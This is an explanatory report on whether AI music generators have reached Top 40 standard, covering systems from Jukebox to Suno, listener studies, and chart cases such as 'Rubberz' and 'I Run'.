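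The main difficulty is length. CD-quality audio has 44,100 samples (measurements of the sound wave) per second, so a four-minute song is a sequence of more than 10 million numbers. GPT-2, OpenAI's language model at the time, worked with sequences of about 1,000 steps.

Jukebox first compresses the audio. An encoder network turns each tiny stretch of sound into a list of numbers, *h*, and then looks for the closest match in a codebook of 2,048 learned entries:

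z = the value of *k* that makes the distance between *h* and *e*ₖ smallest

Here *e*ₖ is entry number *k* in the codebook. Jukebox keeps only the entry's number, *z*, called a token. A decoder network turns tokens back into sound. Training adjusts both networks to bring the reconstruction closer to the original. The developers added a separate penalty for errors in the sound's frequencies, because without it the system reproduced high notes poorly and the music sounded muddy.

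Jukebox has three such codebooks, one for each level of detail. At the coarsest level, one token replaces 128 samples, so a four-minute song shrinks from over 10 million samples to about 83,000 tokens. At the finest level, one token replaces eight samples, which preserves much more of the sound.

The next step is to predict tokens. A transformer, the type of neural network that also underlies chatbots, studied 1.2 million songs and learned to predict each coarse token from the ones before it. To compose, it picks a likely next token, adds it to the sequence and repeats. Two smaller transformers then add the finer levels. In symbols, the probability of a song's tokens is

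P(coarse) × P(middle, given coarse) × P(fine, given middle and coarse)

The first factor covers melody and singing, and the other two mostly add sound quality.

Finally, the system needs instructions, which researchers call conditioning. Jukebox learned from songs labelled with the artist, the genre and each passage's position in the song, so a user could request a style with the same labels. With only these labels, early versions sang with some feeling but mostly babbled. The developers then added a network that processes the lyrics, and the main transformer learned to match each part of the text to the moment it is sung.

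Jukebox could produce songs several minutes long in genres from rock to hip-hop. These technically met the survey's requirement of a complete song as an audio file, but they were nowhere near good enough for the Top 40. The main transformer could process only about 24 seconds of music at once, and Dhariwal and colleagues never heard a chorus repeat. They found the melodies less interesting than human ones, and compression left audible scratchiness. In its announcement of the system, *Jukebox*, OpenAI called the singing "rudimentary" and admitted a "significant gap" between the system's songs and human music. Ten musicians who tried it didn't find it immediately useful.

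It was also slow. Generating the coarse tokens for one minute of music took about an hour, and adding the detail took eight more, so a three-minute song took about 27 hours. Making hundreds of songs and keeping the best one, which the survey's wording seems to allow, would have been a large project.

### What changed in 2023 and 2024?

*A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (Modrzejewski, Kurkowska and Herremans, 2026) dates the turning point to early 2023. Google's MusicLM used a better form of compression, with a series of codebooks that each record the error left by the previous one. It also used a model that places written descriptions and music in the same mathematical space, which let users describe the music they wanted in ordinary words. Meta's MusicGen then showed that a single transformer could generate music from such descriptions.

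Other groups used diffusion models, which start from random noise in the compressed space and remove a little of it at each step, guided by the text, until music remains. These models work on the whole clip at once rather than one token after another, which can make them much faster. But most of the 2023 systems made short instrumental clips.

Full songs came first from companies. Suno launched a generator in 2023 and released its third version in March 2024, and its rival Udio followed in April. Neither company published a technical report, so outsiders don't know exactly how their systems work. The open systems that followed in 2025 give some idea of what is possible:

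- YuE predicts separate tokens for the voice and the accompaniment, and can make songs of up to five minutes.
- DiffRhythm uses a relative of diffusion to make a song of nearly five minutes in seconds.
- SongBloom has a transformer sketch each part of the song before a diffusion model fills in the sound.

This kind of planning addresses Jukebox's lack of structure, and several large systems from 2026 also plan a song before rendering it. Developers have also increasingly added a final round of training on preference judgments from people or automated systems. Modrzejewski and colleagues found that 11 of 25 song generators first released in 2025 and 2026 reported this stage.

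They also concluded that every basic method these systems use was known by 2023. A lab with enough money and music would therefore have had what it needed by then to reach the milestone.

### Did listeners prefer AI music in 2024?

*Benchmarking Music Generation Models and Metrics via Human Preference Studies* (Grötschla, Solak and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence for an early date. The researchers took 500 three-tag combinations, covering things like genre, instrument and mood, from a collection of independent artists' music on the website Jamendo. They gave each combination to 12 models, including Suno v3, Suno v3.5 and Udio as they stood in mid-2024. For 100 of the combinations, they compared every model's track with every other model's and with a human track that had the same tags.

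More than 2,500 people aged 18 to 34 heard pairs of clips and picked the one they preferred. The human tracks lost to both versions of Suno and to Udio. The paper gives a strength score for each model but not for the human tracks. If the 13 scores sum to zero, as is usual with this method, the missing score implies that Suno v3.5 would beat a human track about 66% of the time and Udio would do so about 52% of the time.

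This test was large and blind, and it matched songs sensibly, but it left out most of what makes a pop song. Every clip was ten seconds long, and all were instrumental because many of the models couldn't sing. Listeners therefore didn't hear vocals, lyrics or a repeated chorus, which were Jukebox's main weaknesses. A model could sound better than a Jamendo track for ten seconds and still be far from making a hit.

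### Can people tell AI songs from human ones?

*Echoes of Humanity* (Figueiredo, Martinelli and colleagues, 2025) tested longer songs, many with vocals. It paired songs that Suno users had posted on Reddit between July 2023 and February 2025 with Jamendo songs from a collection compiled in 2019, before these generators existed. The researchers did not control how the AI songs were made, which removes one source of bias, though users presumably posted songs they liked.

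Every pair had one AI song and one human song, but listeners didn't know this and could also answer "both", "neither" or "can't tell". They heard two pairs matched at random and two in which software had rated the songs as very similar. To catch anyone who wasn't paying attention, a fifth pair had Beethoven's Fifth Symphony and an AI song whose lyrics stated that it wasn't human. Of the 653 people who logged in, the team kept the 308 who passed this check and had never heard any of the other songs.

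| Type of pair | Correct, among answers that picked one song as AI |
|---|---|
| Random | 53% (no better than chance) |
| Similar | 66% |
| Similar, with lyrics | 75% |

The percentages leave out the 43% of answers that didn't pick one song and so couldn't be correct. With those answers included, listeners were right about 34% of the time.

Listeners probably did better on similar pairs because the two songs differed in fewer ways unrelated to AI. If one song is metal and the other is pop, an odd sound could belong to the genre. The 75% result is the most relevant to the Top 40, where nearly every song has vocals, and it is evidence against AI having reached that standard. Listeners mentioned vocals most often when they explained their choices, and many described a voice as robotic.

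However, the study used only 15 AI songs, five in the random pairs and ten in the similar pairs, of which one was pop. Some of the songs may date from 2023, when Suno was new. The results fairly represent what ordinary users were posting, but they are a poor guide to the best song Suno could make in early 2025.

#### The 97% figure

In a more famous study, the polling company Ipsos surveyed 9,000 adults in eight countries for the streaming service Deezer (2025) in October 2025. Participants heard three tracks, two by AI and one by people, and 97% "couldn't tell the difference".

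That number is less dramatic than it looks. Terrence O'Brien of The Verge pointed out in *97 percent of people struggle to identify AI music* that anyone who didn't classify all three tracks correctly counted as a failure. Someone tossing a coin for each track would fail 87.5% of the time.

But a 97% failure rate is still worse than coin-tossing would produce. If "don't know" wasn't counted as a failure, many participants must have made the same mistake, such as taking the AI tracks for human ones. The AI tracks were therefore probably quite convincing, but the figure doesn't show how often people recognise AI music.

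The choice of songs is a bigger problem. According to TechCentral.ie's *Research finds many listeners can’t tell difference between real and AI-generated music* (2025), all three were rock, and the human track came from a 1970 album by the British band Juicy Lucy. Deezer didn't explain in its announcement how it picked them. A 1970 recording sounds different from a modern one for reasons unrelated to AI, and three tracks are too few to represent AI music, however many people listen. Deezer also promotes its own technology for detecting AI songs, so it benefits if people can't recognize them by ear.

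#### How much depends on the choice of songs?

Other tests suggest that it matters a great deal. *Melody or Machine* (2025) had people on a public website compare songs without knowing where they came from. Songs that the researchers had collected from the generators Udio and Riffusion ranked as more realistic than the human songs. The researchers' own set of songs from the company Suno scored 1,014, but a set of Suno songs from another team's benchmark scored only 902. On this scale, which comes from chess ratings, the first set would win about 66% of comparisons with the second.

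Differences between companies can be even larger. *Perception of AI-Generated Music* (2025) had listeners rate how human 76 AI songs sounded, without any information about the composer. The 38 songs from Suno averaged 3.64 and the 38 from Stable Audio averaged 2.88, a very large gap compared with the variation between songs. A researcher could therefore make AI music look convincing or unconvincing by choosing the generator.

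### Is a song nobody can identify good enough for the Top 40?

Music that listeners can't identify as AI-made is not necessarily of Top 40 standard. In *From perceptual rule transformation to listener attribution judgments*, listeners with at least three years of conservatory training did no better than chance at judging the origin of excerpts from a small generator built to imitate a personal style. They also misjudged most of the human excerpts. Nobody would expect such a system to write a pop hit, so passing this kind of test must be much easier than writing one.

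A hit is also far from an average song. In late 2025 Deezer was receiving about 50,000 AI tracks a day, or 34% of its uploads, which implies about 97,000 non-AI tracks a day, or 35 million a year. If all 40 places in the Top 40 went to new songs every week, 2,080 songs a year would get there, or about one for every 17,000 non-AI tracks. The real number is much lower because most songs stay for more than a week.

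Listening tests compare typical songs, but the Top 40 milestone depends on the best ones. Suppose every song has a single quality score, human songs' scores follow a bell curve, and the best one in 17,000 human songs is of Top 40 standard. The share of AI songs that reach this standard then depends on both their average quality and how much their quality varies.

| AI songs compared with human songs | Share that reach Top 40 standard |
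|---|---|
| Same average, same variation | 1 in 17,000 |
| Same average, 20% less variation | fewer than 1 in a million |
| Better average (AI wins 66% of comparisons), same variation | about 1 in 1,700 |

In each of the first two rows, listeners comparing one random song from each side would be split evenly, but hits are about 80 times rarer in the second row. Modrzejewski and colleagues note that training a model on people's preferences can make its songs more alike, so less variation is a realistic worry. The third row uses the estimated result for Suno v3.5. If that lead held for complete songs with vocals, a lab could generate a few thousand songs and expect one or two of the required standard.

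Someone would still have to find the songs of Top 40 standard. *APEX* (2026) describes a model built to predict which AI songs people will like. When used to guess listeners' choices between songs, its predictions scored 0.64, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Automatic selection helps somewhat, but a person would probably have to do much of the listening.

The model in the table is crude. Luck and promotion also affect which songs chart, so the quality needed is probably lower than one in 17,000. People also want different things from music. *Understanding Listener Perceptions of AI and Human-Composed Music in Emotional Applications* (2025) reports an experiment in which 152 participants tended to prefer the AI music but found the human music better at producing the intended emotion. It isn't obvious whether preference or emotional effect matters more for a hit.

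A song also doesn't have to pass as human-made to be good enough for the Top 40. Plenty of hits have obviously processed vocals, and a listener who correctly identifies an AI singer may still enjoy the chorus. The 75% result for songs with lyrics is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears that AI fell short of Top 40 standard.

A better test would compare the best AI songs with recent hits. Listeners would recognise the hits, so researchers would need something like unreleased songs by successful writers, or hits from a country whose charts the listeners don't follow. Until someone runs such a test, estimates of the date must rely on indirect evidence.

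### 2024, 2025 or not yet?

The argument for 2024 is that finished AI songs with vocals were widely available by April, and that listeners in a preference test already preferred the instrumental parts to music by independent artists. Only a generator's best work counts, and with millions of people writing prompts, or a lab generating songs in bulk, the best AI song of 2024 must have been far better than a typical one. Whether it was good enough depends mainly on the singing, which the test didn't include.

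Singing is also the main reason to prefer 2025 or 2026. When the Reddit songs, which run up to February 2025, had lyrics, listeners could often tell they were AI-made. Later evidence, including the Deezer survey and the *Melody or Machine* rankings, is more favourable to AI. The broadcaster DW reported that an entirely AI-made song topped a Billboard chart for country downloads in mid-November 2025, though a small number of buyers can be enough for that. By 2026, more developers had caught up. Qwen-Music's developers reported that their system, trained on more than five million hours of audio, matched the best commercial generators in blind tests with experts.

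One reason to answer "not yet" is that people can still hear flaws in AI songs. In November 2026, Peachey's *AI music can be difficult to detect* (2026) still listed giveaways in their vocals, lyrics and instrumentals. *APEX* also blames flaws in AI singing for its predictions working less well on songs with vocals than on instrumentals. But these are problems with AI songs in general, and a hit needs only one song that lacks them or succeeds despite them.

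Another argument is that hardly anyone listens to AI music, but that mostly reflects what people upload. Barmack (2026), in *Apple Music's Big AI Test*, reported that a third of new uploads were synthetic but that these received less than 0.5% of listening. Deezer believes people upload fully AI-generated tracks mainly for fraud, and it found that up to 70% of those tracks' streams were fake. Most of these tracks were probably never serious attempts at a hit.

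MIDiA Research's *Why have we yet to hear an AI-generated hit?* argues that "making music and making music matter" are very different. A hit may need a story, an artist people care about and a company that can win attention. The survey's wording excludes most of these factors. In three studies reported in the University of Dayton's *Listeners say they hate AI music* (2026), people rated an AI song equally highly whether or not it was labelled human-made, but even those who enjoyed AI music were 15–25% less willing to endorse it. Because that reluctance comes from knowing the song's origin, it is better evidence of an AI song's chances on the chart than of its quality.

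Publicly available generators seem slightly more likely to have reached Top 40 standard in 2025 than in 2024. The evidence from 2024 is strongest for instrumentals, and the singing seems to have been the last major problem. It is hard to rule out from listening tests alone that generators still fall short, but that would require a large gap between the best AI songs and the worst songs in the Top 40, and the tests give little reason to expect one.

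The survey's definition of "feasible" moves these dates about a year earlier. If a generator reached the standard in 2025, the task was probably feasible in 2024. If Suno or Udio had already reached it in spring 2024, the date would be 2023. A determined lab might have managed it even sooner. OpenAI trained Jukebox's largest model in four weeks on 512 graphics processors, and a rich lab could have afforded a much bigger attempt, but there is no way to know whether that would have produced a memorable chorus by 2022.

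## Has an AI-made song reached the US Top 40?

As of early December 2026, no AI-made song is known to have reached the US Top 40. The closest is "Rubberz," a synth-pop single by the Los Angeles rapper Fenix Flexin, which had climbed to number 58 on the Hot 100 by the start of August 2026. That was still its listed peak in mid-October.

This answer covers only songs known or suspected to be AI-made. Fenix Flexin denied the rumours about "Rubberz" while it was on the chart, and another hit's use of AI could also be hidden. MusicRadar's *Even Better Than The Real Thing?* noted in November 2025 that AI acts may have charted earlier without anyone noticing. When Billboard listed the AI artists on its charts that autumn, it checked their songs with Deezer's detection tool, according to VICE's *At Least One AI-Generated Artist Has Appeared on the Billboard Charts*.

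A Top 40 song secretly made with AI would probably attract suspicion, as "Rubberz" did before its release. But "Rubberz" was easy to suspect because it had a rapper from Los Angeles singing with a British accent. A more ordinary song might get less scrutiny.

### The "Rubberz" case

Fenix Flexin is a founding member of the rap group Shoreline Mafia. His song "Rubberz" is 1980s-style dance-pop, and critics compared its vocals to Morrissey's. Listeners began to suspect AI when he posted short clips before the release. On 2 June an interviewer asked him whether the song was AI, and he didn't say no. He said he knew this kind of music from childhood because his father played it, according to Stereogum's *Fenix Flexin Denies Viral Song "Rubberz" Is AI-Generated* (2026).

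Fenix Flexin released "Rubberz" on 5 June, with Purps on the Beat credited as producer. Within a week he had denied the rumours that it was AI. He said "No sir" and added that he had recorded the song the same way as all his music, according to XXL's *Fenix Flexin's Viral Song 'Rubberz' Has People Convinced It's AI*. A filmed performance didn't settle the matter, because he appeared to be lip-syncing. Two weeks after the release, fans still couldn't decide what was real, according to illseed's (2026) *Is Fenix Flexin Using AI For "Rubberz" Hit?*.

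The song kept climbing during the argument. Audible Treats, the artist's publicity firm, reported a Hot 100 peak of 63 when the song had passed 45 million streams and was adding 1.2 million a day.

At the end of July, a producer called Medasin published a video arguing that "Rubberz" was made entirely with Treblo, a tool that generates full songs. One of the clips Fenix Flexin posted before the release had "Sonauto" in its file name, which was Treblo's name until two days before the song came out. Medasin then used the software himself, and it produced sounds and lyrics very similar to those in "Rubberz," according to Stereogum's *Fenix Flexin Responds To Viral Breakdown Claiming "Rubberz" Is "Fully" AI-Generated* (2026).

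Fenix Flexin responded by posting the song's stems, the separate recordings of the voice, drums, bass and other instruments. Someone who had recorded a song in a studio would normally have its stems, but software can now also create them by splitting a finished track. Medasin argued that Fenix Flexin had done this to Treblo's output. Catlin (2026), in *Is This Song of the Summer Actually Made With AI?*, reported that the rapper deleted the stems shortly afterwards.

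On 3 August Treblo released a classifier that estimates whether a recording was made with Treblo's software. Stereogum's *Fenix Flexin's "Rubberz" Seemingly Confirmed As AI-Generated By Treblo Exec* (2026) reports that its journalists uploaded the "Rubberz" file from SoundCloud and got the result "Very likely Treblo." The same day, a newsletter quoted Treblo's co-founder, Ryan Tremblay, as saying that someone "appears to have used our model" and that the song's popularity was exciting.

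By 7 August, Fenix Flexin had partly conceded that AI was used. In an Instagram reply to a fan, he wrote that he had never denied using AI and had only said it had "nun to do with the recording process." He also wrote that he hadn't known what the app was until they mixed the song. Catlin (2026), in *So, Uh, One of the Songs of the Summer*, rightly treated this as an admission, but it doesn't establish what the AI did.

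### How much of "Rubberz" did AI make?

The artist has confirmed that AI had a part in "Rubberz." He didn't name the program, but it was almost certainly Treblo. The company says its classifier wrongly flags fewer than 1 in 10,000 songs made without Treblo.

That evidence would be strong even if Treblo had made only 1,000 of every 10,000 songs about as suspicious as "Rubberz." If the classifier catches 90% of Treblo's songs, it would flag 900 of them and about one of the other 9,000, so a flagged song would almost certainly be Treblo's. Treblo measured the error rate itself and benefits from being linked to a hit, so the real rate may be higher. But even at 1%, the classifier would flag about 90 of the other songs, and a flagged song would still be Treblo's about 91% of the time. The file name and Medasin's imitations strengthen the case further.

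Tremblay said that someone "appears" to have used the model, which anyone might conclude from the classifier. He didn't say that the company had found the song in its records, so his comment adds less evidence than some reports suggested.

The amount of human work is much less certain. A classifier can detect Treblo's sound in a file without showing who wrote the words or whether a person also sang on it. There are roughly three possibilities:

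- Treblo wrote and performed the song, and Fenix Flexin released its output with little change.
- Treblo wrote and performed it, and he added his own voice to the recording.
- He sang the song himself, and AI only changed how it sounded.

The third possibility is closest to Fenix Flexin's own account, but it is the hardest to believe, because Medasin got the same vocal style out of the software without Fenix Flexin singing anything. Choosing between the other two is harder. Medasin said the stems contained layers of the rapper's real voice, added on top of the Treblo song "to try to legitimize it," but Fenix Flexin may have recorded those layers for the video rather than for the song people were streaming.

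It is also unclear who wrote the lyrics. Treblo can sing words that a user supplies, but in Medasin's demonstration it also produced lines like those in "Rubberz" without being given them. Nobody has said how many versions the software generated before someone picked this one.

Stereogum and Defector's *Fenix Flexin Puts Bankrolls On The Table And AI On The Charts* both called "Rubberz" the first AI-generated song to enter the Hot 100. That description is probably fair. If the song had climbed another 18 places, it would have met the survey's wording under the first possibility and arguably under the second, where AI still composed the song and a person added to the performance.

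### Which other songs came close?

The table lists the main candidates. Several relied heavily on human writers or singers, and two of the entries are for a version of "I Run" with a human singer.

| Song and act | Chart | Peak | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| *United States* | | | |
| "Rubberz," Fenix Flexin | Hot 100 | 58 | August 2026 |
| "I Run," Haven (human singer) | Bubbling Under Hot 100 | 18 | 2025–26 |
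| "Walk My Walk," Breaking Rust | Country Digital Song Sales | 1 | November 2025 |
| "Find Your Rest," Solomon Ray | Digital Song Sales | 11 | late 2025 |
| "Let Go, Let God," Xania Monet | Hot Gospel Songs | 3 | autumn 2025 |
| "How Was I Supposed to Know?," Xania Monet | Hot R&B Songs | 20 | autumn 2025 |
| "How Was I Supposed to Know?," Xania Monet | Adult R&B Airplay | 30 | November 2025 |
| "Celebrate Me," IngaRose | iTunes US sales | 1 | April 2026 |
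| *Other countries* | | | |
| "I Run," Haven (AI-altered voice) | Australia, main singles chart | 8 | late 2025 |
| "I Run," Haven (AI-altered voice) | UK, main singles chart | 56 | November 2025 |
| "I Run," Haven (human singer) | UK / Germany / Sweden, main singles charts | 9 / 17 / 54 | 2025–26 |
| "Like a Prayer," Josh Fawaz | Australia, Top 20 Australian singles | 2 | May 2026 |

"I Run" might have entered the Hot 100 before "Rubberz". The British production duo Haven released it in October 2025 with a female voice that many people took for the singer Jorja Smith's. Her label and the US record industry's trade body asked streaming services to remove the song, and most did. Billboard kept it off the Hot 100 because of the dispute.

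"I Run" probably wouldn't have reached the Top 40 that week anyway. It had about 3.5 million US streams over four days in early November, a rate of around 6 million a week. In May 2026 a song with 6.4 million US streams entered the Hot 100 at number 76, according to World Music Views' *Popcaan Has Officially Earned His First Entry On The Billboard Hot 100* (2026). But streams of "I Run" had grown more than tenfold in a week, so nobody can say where it would have peaked if the services had left it up.

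The Australian "Like a Prayer" reached number 2 on what appears to be a separate chart for Australian acts, rather than the country's main chart. McGuirk (2026), in *Australia bans AI-generated music*, calls it the "top 20 Australian singles," while the main chart has 50 places. The song was still popular. It led Australia's national airplay charts for four weeks, according to Waworuntu (2026), in *AI Madonna rework was #1 on Australian radio charts*, and it was fourth among Australian singles in late August, a few days before the industry barred wholly AI-generated tracks from its charts.

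"Rubberz" and a song by Xania Monet also reached the top 40 of US radio charts, but these charts each cover one type of station, and neither is the Hot 100 or Pop Airplay, the chart for stations that call themselves Top 40. In November 2025, Monet became the first known AI artist on a Billboard radio chart, Respers France reported in *Xania Monet is the first AI-powered artist to debut*. Audible Treats put "Rubberz" at number 24 on "Rhythmic Radio," a format that plays mostly hip-hop, R&B and dance music.

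### Why is a sales or genre chart easier?

A digital sales chart counts only paid downloads, which few people now buy. About a thousand sales were enough for a place on the country chart that "Walk My Walk" topped, according to ArtistDirect's *Major Record Labels Push Global Chart Rules to Exclude Unlicensed AI Music* (2026).

The Hot 100 requires a far bigger audience. The US record industry counts 150 streams as one download for gold and platinum awards. At that rate, 1,000 downloads equal 150,000 streams, about 2% of the 6.4 million that put a song at number 76, and even 5,000 downloads equal less than an eighth. Billboard uses its own weighting of streams and sales for the Hot 100, so the comparison is rough, but no plausible weighting would make 5,000 downloads equal 6.4 million streams.

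A sales chart can also miss a very popular song that sells almost no copies. "Pop Dat Thang" by the rapper DaBaby topped Billboard's Hot Rap Songs chart in May 2026 after a week with 8 million streams, a radio audience of 20.1 million and a "negligible" number of sales, according to RTTNews' *DaBaby's "Pop Dat Thang" Reaches No. 1*.

Genre charts such as Hot R&B Songs are more demanding because they count streams and airplay as well as sales, but each song competes only with others of the same genre. In 2024 Shoreline Mafia's single "Heat Stick" reached number 27 on the combined R&B and hip-hop chart but only the last few places of the Hot 100. The new version of "I Run" reached number 4 on the dance chart and never entered the Hot 100. It reached number 18 on Bubbling Under, a list of songs just outside the Hot 100, which corresponds very roughly to number 118. Xania Monet's number 20 among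 R&B songs and number 3 among gospel songs are therefore weak evidence of how close she came to the Top 40.

Large numbers of people were choosing to play "Rubberz", which sets it apart from the songs that only reached a sales chart. It was getting 1.2 million streams a day, or more than 8 million a week, though its publicists didn't say how many of those were in the United States.

### Do these songs fit the survey's wording?

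Besides the chart standard, the survey item requires AI to compose the song and to output the complete song as audio. The candidates meet these two requirements to very different degrees.

"Walk My Walk" is the best fit. AI tools produced the vocals, instrumental parts and lyrics, and no human performed on it. The song's credits name one person, Aubierre Rivaldo Taylor, but Relix's *AI-Generated Song Tops Country Sales Chart* notes that details about such releases are rarely available. Taylor may have accepted the first result or sorted through hundreds, and the survey's wording seems to allow either.

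"Find Your Rest" comes close too. The rapper Christopher Townsend wrote it with ChatGPT, had Suno compose and produce it, and then mixed and mastered it himself. Mixing adjusts the balance between parts, and mastering prepares the final recording for release. These last steps don't seem a good reason to reject the song, because a lab could automate them fairly easily. A strict judge could still object that the finished audio file came from Townsend and not from the AI.

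Xania Monet is a harder case because Telisha Jones, a Mississippi songwriter, writes the lyrics and Suno generates the music. Composing usually means writing the music, and many human composers set other people's words, so a lenient judge would count Monet's songs. But the survey specifies a complete song, and the words of a gospel or R&B ballad are a large part of why people like it. If one of Monet's songs had reached the Top 40, researchers could reasonably have disagreed about whether it counted.

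The original "I Run" doesn't meet the survey item's requirement because AI altered a human performance instead of producing one. Its makers say that they wrote the song and produced it with ordinary studio software. One of them, Harrison Walker, sang it, and they used Suno to turn his voice into a woman's. Even if the result had sounded exactly like Jorja Smith, a person would still have supplied the melody, timing and phrasing. The item doesn't forbid a cloned voice, so a system that wrote a new song and sang it in a famous singer's voice could meet the requirement.

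The second version has even less AI in it. Haven released it in November 2025 with the singer Kaitlin Aragon replacing the altered voice, and this is the version that reached the UK top ten. Re-singing a song removes the AI audio that the survey requires, even if AI had written every note, though a hit made that way would still be good evidence that AI can compose.

"Like a Prayer" fails for the opposite reason. AI generated the vocals and drums, but the song is Madonna's hit from 1989. Its success suggests that listeners will accept an AI singer on a tune they already love, but it provides no evidence that AI can write a tune they would love.

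The song that placed highest on main national charts abroad was therefore written by people, while the songs that best fit the wording appeared on charts that are much easier to enter. "Rubberz" is the only song that may fit the wording and also had a mass audience in the United States.

### What about hits that used AI as a tool?

If any use of AI counted, AI would have met the milestone by 2023. The Beatles' "Now and Then" reached number 7 on the Hot 100 that November. Machine learning software had separated John Lennon's voice from the piano on an old home recording, but it did not compose the song. Lennon wrote and sang it in the 1970s, and the other Beatles played on it.

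Studio tools of this kind are now common. Charli XCX, for example, used an AI plug-in called Concatenator on the last song of her 2026 album, according to Stereogum. Purps on the Beat has argued that Auto-Tune, the pitch-correction software singers have used since the late 1990s, is basically AI. By that standard, the Top 40 has included many AI songs for decades, and the survey question would have been pointless when researchers first answered it in 2016.

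A sensible test is whether AI did the work the survey describes, regardless of whether the artist used the word "AI." Applying it requires knowing how the artist made the song, and accounts can conflict even when the artist is open about it. Catlin reported that the rapper Tyga admitted using AI on his 2026 album *$tarface* but said that the writing and all the vocals were his. Defector describes the same record as a whole album of AI-generated pop. If one of its songs had been a Top 40 hit, deciding whether it counted would have required settling that disagreement.

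## Is the chart a fair test of what AI can do?

A chart position is a rough measure of how good a song is, and a worse one for AI songs than for human ones. Luck, fame and promotion affect every song's chances. Some listeners also dislike the idea of AI songs, and since 2026 the rules of some charts have excluded them. Most of these problems make AI look less capable than it is.

### How much of a hit is luck?

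A song is normally released only once, so nobody can see how it would have done with different luck. Salganik, Dodds and Watts got around this problem by building a small online music market and running several copies of it (*Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, 2006).

The researchers recruited 14,341 people, mostly through a website for teenagers, and offered them 48 songs by unknown bands. Participants could play a song, rate it from one to five stars and then download it. One group saw only the names of the bands and songs. The other group also saw how many times earlier participants had downloaded each song. The researchers split this second group at random into eight "worlds", and people saw only the download counts from their own world, which started at zero for every song. The worlds had the same songs and the same kind of listeners,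 so any large differences between them had to come from chance and from people following each other.

Listeners in the group without download counts couldn't copy one another, so each song's share of downloads in that group served as a measure of its quality. Quality here means appeal to these particular listeners, which is also roughly what "good enough to reach the Top 40" means.

The researchers ran the experiment twice. The first time, they showed the songs in a grid in random order. The second time, they gave the people who could see the download counts a single list with the most downloaded song at the top, much like a chart. Both times, the popular songs took a larger share of downloads in all eight worlds than in the group without counts, and the ranked list increased this inequality.

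Showing download counts also made success harder to predict. To measure this, Salganik and colleagues compared each song's share of downloads between every pair of worlds and averaged the differences. If a song had 2% of downloads in one world, 5% in a second and 8% in a third, the differences would be 3, 3 and 6 points, with an average of 4. Across the 48 songs, the average difference was larger between worlds than between random halves of the group that saw no counts, and it was larger still when the songs appeared in a ranked list.

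Quality still mattered, in that the most appealing songs seldom did badly and the least appealing seldom did well, but almost any result was possible for the others. Even the most appealing songs varied a lot in popularity, and their share of downloads was the hardest to predict.

A market of 48 songs with no radio, advertising or conversation between listeners is very different from the Hot 100. Salganik and colleagues expected social influence to be far stronger in the real world, which suggests that luck matters more there.

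*Leading the Herd Astray*, a follow-up experiment with 12,207 participants, tested what happens when the download counts are false. The researchers reversed the songs' apparent popularity, so that unpopular songs looked like hits. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, though this did not hold for the market as a whole. Buying fake streams or advertising heavily may therefore win real listeners for a song that few people would otherwise have played.

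### How many good songs would it take to get one hit?

If luck matters this much, a song good enough for the Top 40 has only some chance *p* of getting there. If *n* such songs come out and their outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one charts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. The table shows how many songs are needed to reach a given chance.

| Chance that each song charts | Songs needed for a 50% chance of a hit | Songs needed for a 95% chance |
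|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 | 29 |
| 1% | 69 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 693 | 2,995 |

Suppose each AI song of hit quality has a 1% chance of reaching the Top 40, and people release 20 such songs a year with a serious attempt at promotion. The chance of at least one hit would reach 50% after about three and a half years and 95% after about 15. The first AI hit could therefore come years after the first AI song of hit quality, without any improvement in the technology in between. This calculation treats the songs' chances as independent, but a new chart rule or a change in public mood would affect all of them at once, which could make the wait even longer.

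But AI songs are plentiful. Deezer was receiving nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day in June 2026, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Majors, Believe, BMG, Concord, HYBE and more propose chart eligibility rules*. If AI songs matched human ones in average quality and in variety, perhaps one in 17,000 would be good enough for the Top 40, which is about five a day or 1,900 a year. If each of those had a 0.1% chance of becoming a hit, the chance of at least one hit in a year would be about 85%.

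No such hit is known, so at least one of those numbers is probably too high. Either far fewer AI songs are good enough, or a typical upload that is good enough has much less than a one in a thousand chance of becoming a hit. We can't tell which from the chart alone. The second explanation is plausible because most uploads have no known artist and nobody promoting them.

### What does a song need besides quality?

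An established artist has fans who will play a new song in its first week whatever it sounds like. The rapper on "Rubberz", the AI song that came closest to the Top 40, already had an audience. The same song from an anonymous account might have gone unnoticed.

A trend on a short-video app can make a song popular even if the artist has no following. Mixmag's *Jorja Smith's label condemns similarities in AI-assisted vocal on HAVEN.'s 'I Run'* reports that "I Run", by the then unknown duo Haven, collected over 1.95 billion views across some 503,000 TikTok videos. The song reached number 11 on Spotify in the US before streaming services removed it, according to the law firm CMS's *AI, voice cloning, and the future of music royalties* (2026). But many listeners thought they were hearing Jorja Smith, so some of the song's appeal may have come from its resemblance to a human star.

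Radio stations also choose songs for reasons other than quality. Lochrie (2026) reported in *Australian DJ Adds AI Credits to Top Charting Song After Backlash* that the Australian producer Josh Fawaz added AI credits to his cover of "Like a Prayer" in July 2026, after an investigation by the broadcaster ABC. More than a week after the controversy broke, the cover was still third on the radio chart and stations were playing it more often than before, according to The Music's *Australian Commercial Radio On AI Music*. On key stations it made up a quarter of the Australian music played during the day. Stations must fill a quota of Australian music, so a familiar tune by a local producer is useful to them even if it isn't especially good.

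#### Does it matter if listeners know?

In a July 2026 survey by the data company Luminate, 38% of Americans said they were less interested in music made with generative AI and 28% said they were more interested, according to Hypebot's *The AI Chart Rules Ask if a Record Is Human* (2026). It is less clear whether knowing that a song used AI changes what people listen to. "Like a Prayer" stayed popular after Fawaz disclosed the use of AI, but it had Madonna's tune and months of momentum by then.

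Experiments that change only whether music is labeled as AI-made are better evidence. The University of Dayton's studies found people 15–25% less willing to endorse AI music, even when they enjoyed it. In a market where listeners follow each other, that penalty could decide whether a song gains or loses listeners, even if it looks small.

Suppose every 100 listeners bring in 110 new ones the following week. After ten weeks, the weekly audience is 2.6 times its original size. If listeners bring in 20% fewer people because they know a machine made the song, every 100 bring in only 88, and the audience falls to 28% of its original size over the same period. This assumes that endorsements translate directly into new listeners, which is a guess. Curiosity about AI music may instead attract listeners, and the argument over whether "Rubberz" was AI gave the song free publicity.

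### Which charts exclude AI songs?

In January 2026 the folk-pop song "Jag vet, du är inte min" ("I know, you're not mine"), by an AI-created singer called Jacub, topped Spotify's rankings in Sweden. Milmo (2026) reported in *Partly AI-generated folk-pop hit barred from Sweden's official charts* that the song never entered the official Swedish chart because the organisers ruled it ineligible. The official chart therefore doesn't show how many people played it.

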